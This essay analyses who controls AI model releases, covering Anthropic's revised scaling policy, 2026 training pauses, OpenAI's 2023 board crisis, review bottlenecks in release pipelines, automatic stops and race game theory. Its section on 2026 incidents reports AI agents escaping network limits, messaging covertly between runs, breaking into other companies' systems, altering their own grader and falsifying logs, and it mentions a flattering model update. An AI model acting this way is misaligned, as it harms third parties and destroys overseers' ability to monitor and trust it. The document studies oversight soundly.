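Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

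Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It then promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

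Anthropic has therefore promised to delay when it has a lead, or when everyone else is being careful too. The promise does not cover a close race with a careless competitor, which the company considers likely enough to prepare for. Even when Anthropic leads, keeping the promise may eventually end the obligation, since each month of delay reduces the lead that required it.

The policy has a safeguard for a close race. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that others are imposing the same risks anyway, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Either could refuse, which is the clearest veto in the procedure apart from that of the two executives. However, the executives approve the argument first, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, so the board and trustees may have to insist that the clause applies before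 they can use it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses about rivals too.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | What a less careful rival can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The company's risk specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if the case rests largely on rivals' conduct | The promise to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
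| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, whose decision the board can reverse | OpenAI may relax its requirements, after saying so publicly and checking that this does not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Google DeepMind may hold off on some safeguards if other developers do not adopt them |

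In the February rewrite, Anthropic gave up a duty to stop, but its executives could halt a model just as easily in March as in January. In April the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The rewrite weakened the position of anyone who might want a halt that the executives don't want. An employee or a trustee could once have told the chief executive that he was about to break a published promise, which is a much stronger objection than saying he was about to make a mistake.

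### The stops of 2026

OpenAI paused training in August and again in September 2026, after AI agents it was testing had broken into the company Hugging Face in July. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI explained that it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

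OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained the decision, but that doesn't establish who made it. The company's published procedure assigned it to the chief executive or a delegate. Customers could still use the earlier Astra model, which OpenAI had begun releasing that same month. OpenAI therefore gave up an improvement to a product it was already selling, a smaller sacrifice than having nothing to sell.

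Anthropic had made a bigger sacrifice earlier in the year. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

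The measures he announced on 30 November went further. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Small-scale research continued. According to WPXI, no particular incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

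On a trial basis, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Work on safety and security is exempt if the company has judged the model safe to use internally. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If a new one arrives every month or two, the wait covers roughly a quarter to a half of the time before the next. Its effect depends heavily on how strictly Anthropic separates safety research from other research, because the same experiment can often serve both.

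Anthropic's staff were already using those unreleased models, and a pause in general release does not stop them from doing so. Employees with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That figure is rough because it comes from informal polls and interviews in which people guessed at their own productivity.

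Tech Trenches objects, more basically, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company sets the schedule and, in the commentary's words, "Anthropic decides what satisfied means". Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Mythos 5.2 in November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

The commentary includes some evidence against the suspicion it raises. Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it had recently delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement there could expose the company to legal claims, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The decision was therefore at least five weeks old when it made the news, and Anthropic had first disclosed it as a risk to the business. That fits better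 with Anthropic expecting the delay to cost it money than with Anthropic inventing a delay for publicity.

### Releases that went ahead anyway

Staff have lost some arguments over releases. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week so that it could launch on its planned date in May. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. Even if the testers were free to report a serious problem, they had very little time to find one.

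In the other case, in April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to the same model, and some of its expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measured results were good and users in a trial liked it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so much that it alarmed many users, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that the launch had been a mistake, and that in future it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results were good.

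Here the testers had noticed the problem in time, but they could not express it as a score, and the executives gave more weight to scores. The testers needed someone senior to treat an expert's unease as a reason to wait. Extra time or a better off switch would not have helped much. Unease is difficult to write into a rule, because some expert will feel uneasy about almost any model.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. The public learned of these two because employees spoke to a newspaper and because a failure was too visible for the company to ignore. The public would probably not hear about an objection that executives overrode without later harm, or one that led them to quietly drop a plan.

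### When a board overrules the chief executive

Formally, a board outranks everyone else in this procedure. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used its authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

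The directors had the formal authority they needed. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that they had acted within their discretion. But they lacked independence, in the sense that the company could not survive if they said no. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the board would have had authority over an organisation with hardly any employees. Truman could not get MacArthur to comply either, but his dismissal of the general lasted, unlike the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

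It is uncertain how far this applies to stopping a release. According to the same review, the directors' decision was not driven by concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Employees who would resign over the removal of a popular chief executive might not resign over a two-month launch delay, particularly if some of them had asked for it. But a chief executive who knows that the staff would leave with him can also resist smaller demands, and may never have to mention their support to do so.

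Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's earlier launch from Twitter. Even with an absolute veto over releases, the board could not have blocked a launch it didn't know about in advance.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 dealt with some of these weaknesses. The company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before they let the change go ahead. One condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board that can require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and see its information.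 On safety questions, directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

This committee is better placed than the 2023 board in authority, information and independence. OpenAI also can't remove the arrangement just by editing it, as it could with its own framework, because it made these promises to two state officials. But Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question, because the executives had already decided to wait, which left the committee nothing to overrule. If the committee did order a halt that the executives opposed, staff could still side with the executives, as they did in 2023.

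### A choice that executives can take back

The executives who stopped a model in 2026 could start it again. Amodei presents Anthropic's November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Critics such as Tech Trenches doubt the value of a pause on those terms. Anthropic had already dropped one promise to pause after deciding it was unwise, so it may drop a milder one too.

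On Morriss's definition, a company's ability to stop is no weaker because using it is optional. If Amodei could not resume training, he would no longer be deciding whether to pause. People who say that competition makes stopping impossible therefore have to explain why Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and why OpenAI cancelled a launch on the eve of its own conference. These delays were short, so competition may still limit how long a company can stop.

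Executives can stop a release, but that does not make a worried engineer or anyone else safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The companies that stopped releases in 2026 did so voluntarily. Amodei does not think this is enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants the law to require developers to hold such models back.

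Executives who are willing to stop releases can also, in good faith, stop too few. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that optimism is mistaken, a chief executive who shares it will miss some reasons to hold a model back. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive and could disagree, but the safety staff can only advise.

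Anthropic is due to decide in January 2027 whether its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin. If everyone agrees, the decision will add little to the evidence from November. We would learn far more if the safety staff wanted another month and the executives did not.

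## When software prepares or takes the decision faster than people can check it

Anthropic's executives gave themselves until January to decide about one training run. Most deployment decisions at a software company are far smaller and more frequent. An engineer or an AI agent changes a few lines of code or a chatbot's standing instructions, and customers may be using the new version within the hour. A release pipeline, a chain of programs that test a change and put it into use, largely decides whether the change goes out, and no executive reviews it.

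### From a proposed change to a live system

Pipelines vary, but a typical one for an AI product has six steps.

| Step | What happens | What a person sees | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An engineer or an AI agent writes the change | A description and the altered lines | Rewrite or withdraw it |
| Automated tests | Programs run the new version on cases with known answers | A pass or fail for each test | Look into a failure, or add a test |
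| Automated grading | Another AI model scores answers that can't be marked simply right or wrong | A score and perhaps some samples | Read more samples and dispute the score |
| Approval | The pipeline collects the results and asks for consent | A summary and a button | Refuse, if the pipeline asks anyone at all |
| Rollout | A small share of users gets the new version, then everyone | Charts of errors, speed and complaints | Pause the rollout |
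| Rollback | The pipeline restores the old version if a measurement crosses a limit | An alert, often after the event | Order a rollback that the software missed |

A person can step in at any of these points. But at the approval step, the reviewer mostly sees what earlier programs reported. If nobody wrote a test for a certain kind of failure, the summary won't mention it, and the reviewer has no particular reason to look for it. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the reviewer keeps the right to refuse but loses control to whoever did the checking, which here is software.

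The checking software can be faulty too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that its validation program had passed because of a bug. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the corrected version and had to be repaired by hand. The company had also sent the update to everyone at once. Sending it to a small group first could have revealed the fault before it reached the rest.

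An AI grader may also judge well in one setting and badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Anthropic tried again with better models and better oversight, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive, and results at its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Anyone who had approved a wider rollout based on the results at Anthropic's offices would have been wrong despite having good evidence.

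### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company has four reviewers who each spend six hours a day reading proposed changes, for a total of 1,440 minutes. If 400 changes arrive each day, the reviewers have 3.6 minutes for each one. If AI tools double the number of changes to 800, they have 1.8 minutes for each, although they still have the same authority.

Doubling may be a modest assumption. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into its shared software as in 2024. Claude wrote much of the code, and the engineers directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates productivity gains. Line counts may better reflect reviewers' workload, since someone has to read the useless lines too. If the number of changes in the example grew eightfold,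 each would get 27 seconds of review, and the company would need 32 reviewers to get back to 3.6 minutes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Under this law, if one part of a process used to take a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

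1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing a change takes 70 per cent of the time and reviewing it takes 30 per cent, making the writing eight times as fast makes the whole process about 2.6 times as fast. Review then takes 77 per cent of the time. Even instant writing would make the process only 3.3 times as fast. A manager who wants to release changes sooner than that has to shorten the review.

Reviewers can read some changes carefully and skip the rest. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, the four of them can manage 72 a day, or 18 per cent of 400 changes. Suppose four of the 400 are dangerous. Reviewers who pick at random will read, on average, fewer than one of the four. A program that sorts changes by risk might put all four at the top of the pile, which would make 72 careful readings much safer than 400 hasty ones. But the program then determines which changes people read, and they would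 miss any dangerous change it ranked below 72nd.

Whole models can also arrive faster than anyone can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for each new generation: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had specified in advance. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems of the last. They don't claim that control is lost once checking takes longer than building.

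Something like this may have happened at Anthropic in 2026. METR published its review of the risk from the company's 15 July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. METR only began work at the company on 12 August and was also doing a larger study, so it could probably have finished the review sooner if that had been its only task. Anthropic had also assessed the July models itself. Still, METR's review came too late for anyone who wanted to read it before deciding whether to train the next models.

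It is uncertain how much AI development is speeding up. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that its index, which covers tasks with easily checked answers, might exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

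These differences can determine whether a review finishes before the next improvement is ready. Suppose an improvement used to take eight weeks to build and needs a four-week review. At 1.4 times the old pace, building takes 5.7 weeks, so the review finishes well before the next improvement is ready. At 1.9 times, it finishes with about a day to spare. At 2.9 times, the next improvement is ready after 2.8 weeks, while the reviewers are still checking the last one.

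METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers still use mainly as an assistant. The share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to the company's own index, published that September. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. People supervised the work, but the index doesn't measure how closely.

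### What people do with the power to refuse

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission to act. That rate could reflect automatic approval, or careful checking if 93 per cent of the requests are harmless. To tell which, one would need to know how often users approve the harmful ones.

Many users also stop approving each step. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, newcomers let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and intervening when needed. This may be a better use of their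 attention, provided they can see when something is going wrong.

Researchers can test whether people catch software's mistakes by inserting some deliberately. In a randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from a language model. Half the doctors got sound suggestions throughout, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors who got the flawed suggestions scored about 14 percentage points lower, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the suggestions. The trial was small and tested diagnosis of written cases, not treatment of patients.

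Overriding an algorithm more often would not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants on bail. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, partly because they made better use of relevant information that it didn't have.

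Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though it tended to help when the person was the better one. A reviewer who makes decisions slightly worse on average may still be worth keeping if she catches one disaster, so a company needs more reason to remove its human reviewers than that the software outperforms them. Averages over ordinary cases are little evidence of whether reviewers catch disasters.

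There is some evidence that people catch the software's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show staff wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family to check the score against, which a reviewer looking at a pipeline's summary often lacks.

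Older cases from insurance and public benefits are less encouraging. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months after a program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster. In Poland, a computer sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Employment office staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

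In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do checks that the evidence indicates people can't do reliably. He also argued that such policies make bad systems look acceptable and let agencies blame front-line staff for failures. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed human oversight works before adopting the system.

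### What OpenAI saw in May and understood in July

Requiring approval only helps if actions are submitted for approval. In the best-known AI incident of 2026, the agents took actions that no pipeline had sent to a reviewer.

Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a United Nations scientific panel's brief, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of this traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until July.

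METR investigated the July attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack. At ten seconds per item, the four reviewers from the earlier example would need eight working days to look at everything. Even after reading every message, they might miss what hundreds of agents were doing together.

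The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. OpenAI had authority over these agents throughout and the technical means to shut down the computers they ran on, but it acted only a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face therefore had to stop the attack itself, without any authority over the agents.

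OpenAI had also wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the service they had been using, but this didn't fix the underlying problem. The agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. By the time OpenAI paused some of its training, it knew much more about what it was stopping.

Rosenbacke and colleagues caution against using one two-month delay to estimate how long recognition usually takes. They think developers should record the time between the first sign of trouble and an adequate assessment of it, because a right to stop is of little use during that interval.

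Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but it searched the roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. At 3.6 minutes per transcript, four people would need 352 working days to read them all.

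Records like these are useful only if the agents can't tamper with them. OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a separate system to record what an agent does, much as banks don't let traders settle their own trades. A pipeline with automated grading needs the same separation. Otherwise, a reviewer may approve a score that the software under test has changed.

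### Stops fixed in advance

People can control software that they can't keep up with by setting its limits beforehand. Engineers do this for a car's fuel injection, which nobody supervises as it runs. Manheim and Homewood count this as control, and give the similar example of medical pumps that work within fixed doses and flow rates. Stock exchanges apply the idea to whole markets. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. In March 2020 the rule halted the market four times without anyone having to argue for a halt during the panic.

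AI developers could do much the same. A pipeline can stop a rollout when errors exceed a limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless a named owner renews it. Anthropic sets a similar limit by waiting 14 days before it lets a new model help build its successor. Amodei proposes writing such a limit into law, to block models whose safety lags behind their abilities.

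It is hard to choose what should trigger an automatic stop. A market halt can be tied to a share index, but no comparable public number measures how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, had good scores, so a stop tied to those scores would have let it through. Manheim and Homewood point out that designers can build reliable limits only if they know the system and get enough feedback about what it is doing. If an agent's surroundings keep changing and nobody has restricted what it may do, they consider the task impossible with current methods. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar gap in the European Union's AI Act, which is based on the tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. One answer is to limit what an agent can reach, such as which accounts it can use and how much it can spend, because those limits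 don't require anyone to predict what it will try.

The limit also has to be connected to the system it is supposed to stop. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake while installing new software and lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also has no automatic halt.

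A badly chosen limit can make matters worse. In January 2016 China began halting share trading when prices fell 5 per cent and closing the market for the day when they fell 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The regulator then suspended the rule. An AI developer that saw a capability threshold approaching might likewise rush to deploy a model before the threshold applied.

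The rule for changes that nobody has decided on also matters. The four reviewers can properly read only 72 of the day's 400 changes. If the pipeline releases everything that nobody has refused by evening, the other 328 go live unread. Requiring approval would make them wait, so an overload would delay deployment instead of removing the check, even though the reviewers have no more time or knowledge. However, after 20 working days the queue would hold 6,560 changes, and managers would soon want to exempt the harmless ones. That would be sensible for spelling corrections, but someone has to decide what counts as harmless, and a bad decision could let more changes through than a hundred hasty approvals.

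Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that setting a rule in advance moves judgement into defining the trigger, measuring it and deciding whether it has been met. A developer could, for instance, start its building clock late or define a completed review so narrowly that it leaves out the hard questions. They want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks and publish any override.

Somebody also has to decide when to restart a system that has been stopped. An exchange can reopen after 15 minutes because the pause was meant to give traders time to think. A model that has failed a safety test will be no safer after 15 minutes, so restarting it should depend on new evidence. At most AI companies, the people who judge that evidence are employees, and their company loses money while the model is off.

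## Whether competition and investors leave a company free to stop

A company that keeps a model off the market loses sales, and its rivals may pick them up. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude and chose not to release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. It was free to make that choice, but it could not stop other companies from releasing chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

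The strongest argument that control over deployment is an illusion starts from cases where several companies can build much the same system and at least one will release it whatever the rest do. A company that stops then only changes who deploys it. If that company was also the most careful, the public may end up worse off. Google's Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that the company had built a facial recognition tool and withheld it. By 2020 a small firm, Clearview AI, was selling one to American police.

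### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and societies mostly adapt to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a careful version in his essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He observed that people often make the same invention independently at about the same time, that inventors rarely skip a stage, and that people can roughly predict what will come next. If existing knowledge largely determines the next invention, one inventor's refusal makes little difference. But Heilbroner thought determinism applied mainly to societies like his own, where markets had sped up technical change and the institutions for guiding it were still weak. Stronger institutions could therefore give people back some control.

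Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is more about what happens once people depend on a technology. They rearrange their work to suit it, then adjust their goals to what it can provide, which Winner called reverse adaptation. A hospital that lets its records staff go because software now writes the notes will find it hard to switch the software off, even if it has no competitors. Winner thought people could still act, and he suggested disconnecting or dismantling some systems to learn how much depended on them.

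Neither book fully explains why people might not wait even if they would all prefer to. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which he called military-economic adaptationism. States and companies try different technologies. Those whose technologies bring them wealth or military strength expand, and their rivals copy them, lose to them or go out of business. The surviving technologies are the ones that help their owners compete, whether or not anyone would have chosen them for other reasons. Suppose five AI companies differ only in caution, and the most cautious one loses its customers and closes. The industry becomes less cautious on average without any executive changing their mind.

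Dafoe also thought the answer depends on scale. Competition may determine much of what happens across a continent over a century and still leave people plenty of choice in one place over a few years. So an argument about the long run can't show that Anthropic was unable to hold Mythos back for about four months in 2026. Those months could matter even if a rival later released a similar model, because people could use them to repair the software that such a model might attack.

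### Technologies that people held back

People have shown restraint with some new technologies in the past. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only two airlines ever flew it with passengers, and they retired it in 2003. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975.

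Biological weapons are a more troubling case. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Yet stopping does not seem to have harmed the United States much, probably because it already had nuclear weapons.

Japan's rulers restricted firearms from the seventeenth century, though historians dispute how far they went. The country rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. This fits Dafoe's account well, since the restraint lasted while no rival was near enough to take advantage of it.

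A determinist can reply that supersonic airliners and germ weapons offered little to whoever went ahead alone, while advanced AI may bring enormous profits and military strength. If so, the size of the advantage matters more than the number of historical examples on either side.

### A game between two companies

A simple game shows how much depends on that advantage. Two companies each have a risky new model and must choose whether to wait or ship without knowing what the other will choose. If both wait, each gets 3, because they have time to make their models safer and neither loses ground. If both ship, each gets 1. A company that waits while the other ships gets 0. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the same payoffs apply to the other with the roles reversed.

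| | The other waits | The other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Ship, if shipping alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ship, if shipping alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If shipping alone yields 4, each company does better by shipping, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other ships. So both ship and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of the race argument.

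If shipping alone pays only 2, a company that expects its rival to wait should wait too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare. Let p be the probability that the rival waits. The company's average payoffs are:

Waiting: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Shipping: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

If p is the probability that the rival waits, a company gets 3p on average from waiting and 1 + p from shipping, so waiting is at least as good when p is 0.5 or more. A company that thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to wait gets 1.2 on average from waiting and 1.4 from shipping, so it ships. At 60 per cent it gets 1.8 from waiting and 1.6 from shipping, so it waits. Both companies can therefore end up shipping only because each doubts that the other will wait.

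This makes verification decisive in a stag hunt. Suppose the doubtful company at 40 per cent gets a report from an inspector inside its rival that the rival is waiting. The inspector correctly confirms a real wait 95 per cent of the time, but mistakes secret preparations for a wait 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rival is waiting rises to

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.76

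and the company should now wait. If the rival can hide its work well enough to fool the inspector 70 per cent of the time, the same report raises the probability to only 47.5 per cent, and the company should still ship. The rival needs similar evidence in return, because its own decision depends on what it expects the first company to do.

More companies make this harder. If any one of five competing companies can spoil the wait by going ahead, each has to trust the other four. Even if each of those four is independently 80 per cent likely to wait, the chance that all four will wait is only 41 per cent.

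In the prisoner's dilemma, a reliable report that the rival is waiting isn't enough, because shipping still has the higher payoff. The companies also need a penalty for shipping. Any penalty greater than 1 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did, but someone would have to detect the launch and impose it. Rivals who meet repeatedly can also punish each other. If one ships and the other then ships in every later round, the defector gains 1 at once but loses 2 in each of those later rounds. Defecting is worthwhile only if the company values each round at less than a third of the one before it, or thinks that winning this round will end the contest. Some people expect that the first company to build a superintelligence will end the contest this way.

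### What the companies say they would do together

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). In that passage, the signatories ask for the ability to slow down but do not claim that it is time to use it.

Amodei took up the phrase in September, when he proposed an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of AI progress, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. That describes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to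 a company, the key step in making any such commitment verifiable. He also warns that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work, Rosenbacke and colleagues report.

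Musk's version would be easier to check because everyone can see a public launch. But it would leave companies free to use ever stronger models internally, where rivals can't see them without something like embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz complains that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators see too little, companies in the stag hunt may still not know whether their rivals are cooperating.

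Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, which would leave fewer companies to persuade at first. Rivals have accepted inspection before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, though missiles are easier to count than training runs.

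On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. A shared limit could still help companies in a stag hunt by settling what counts as waiting, but each would have to trust the others' figures.

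### Which game they are in

These statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are playing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rival to wait, because shipping alone yields 4 and shipping together yields 1. A company in a stag hunt that has already decided to ship also wants its rival to wait, because shipping alone yields 2 and shipping together yields 1. Either company could sincerely sign a call for joint restraint and then ship anyway.

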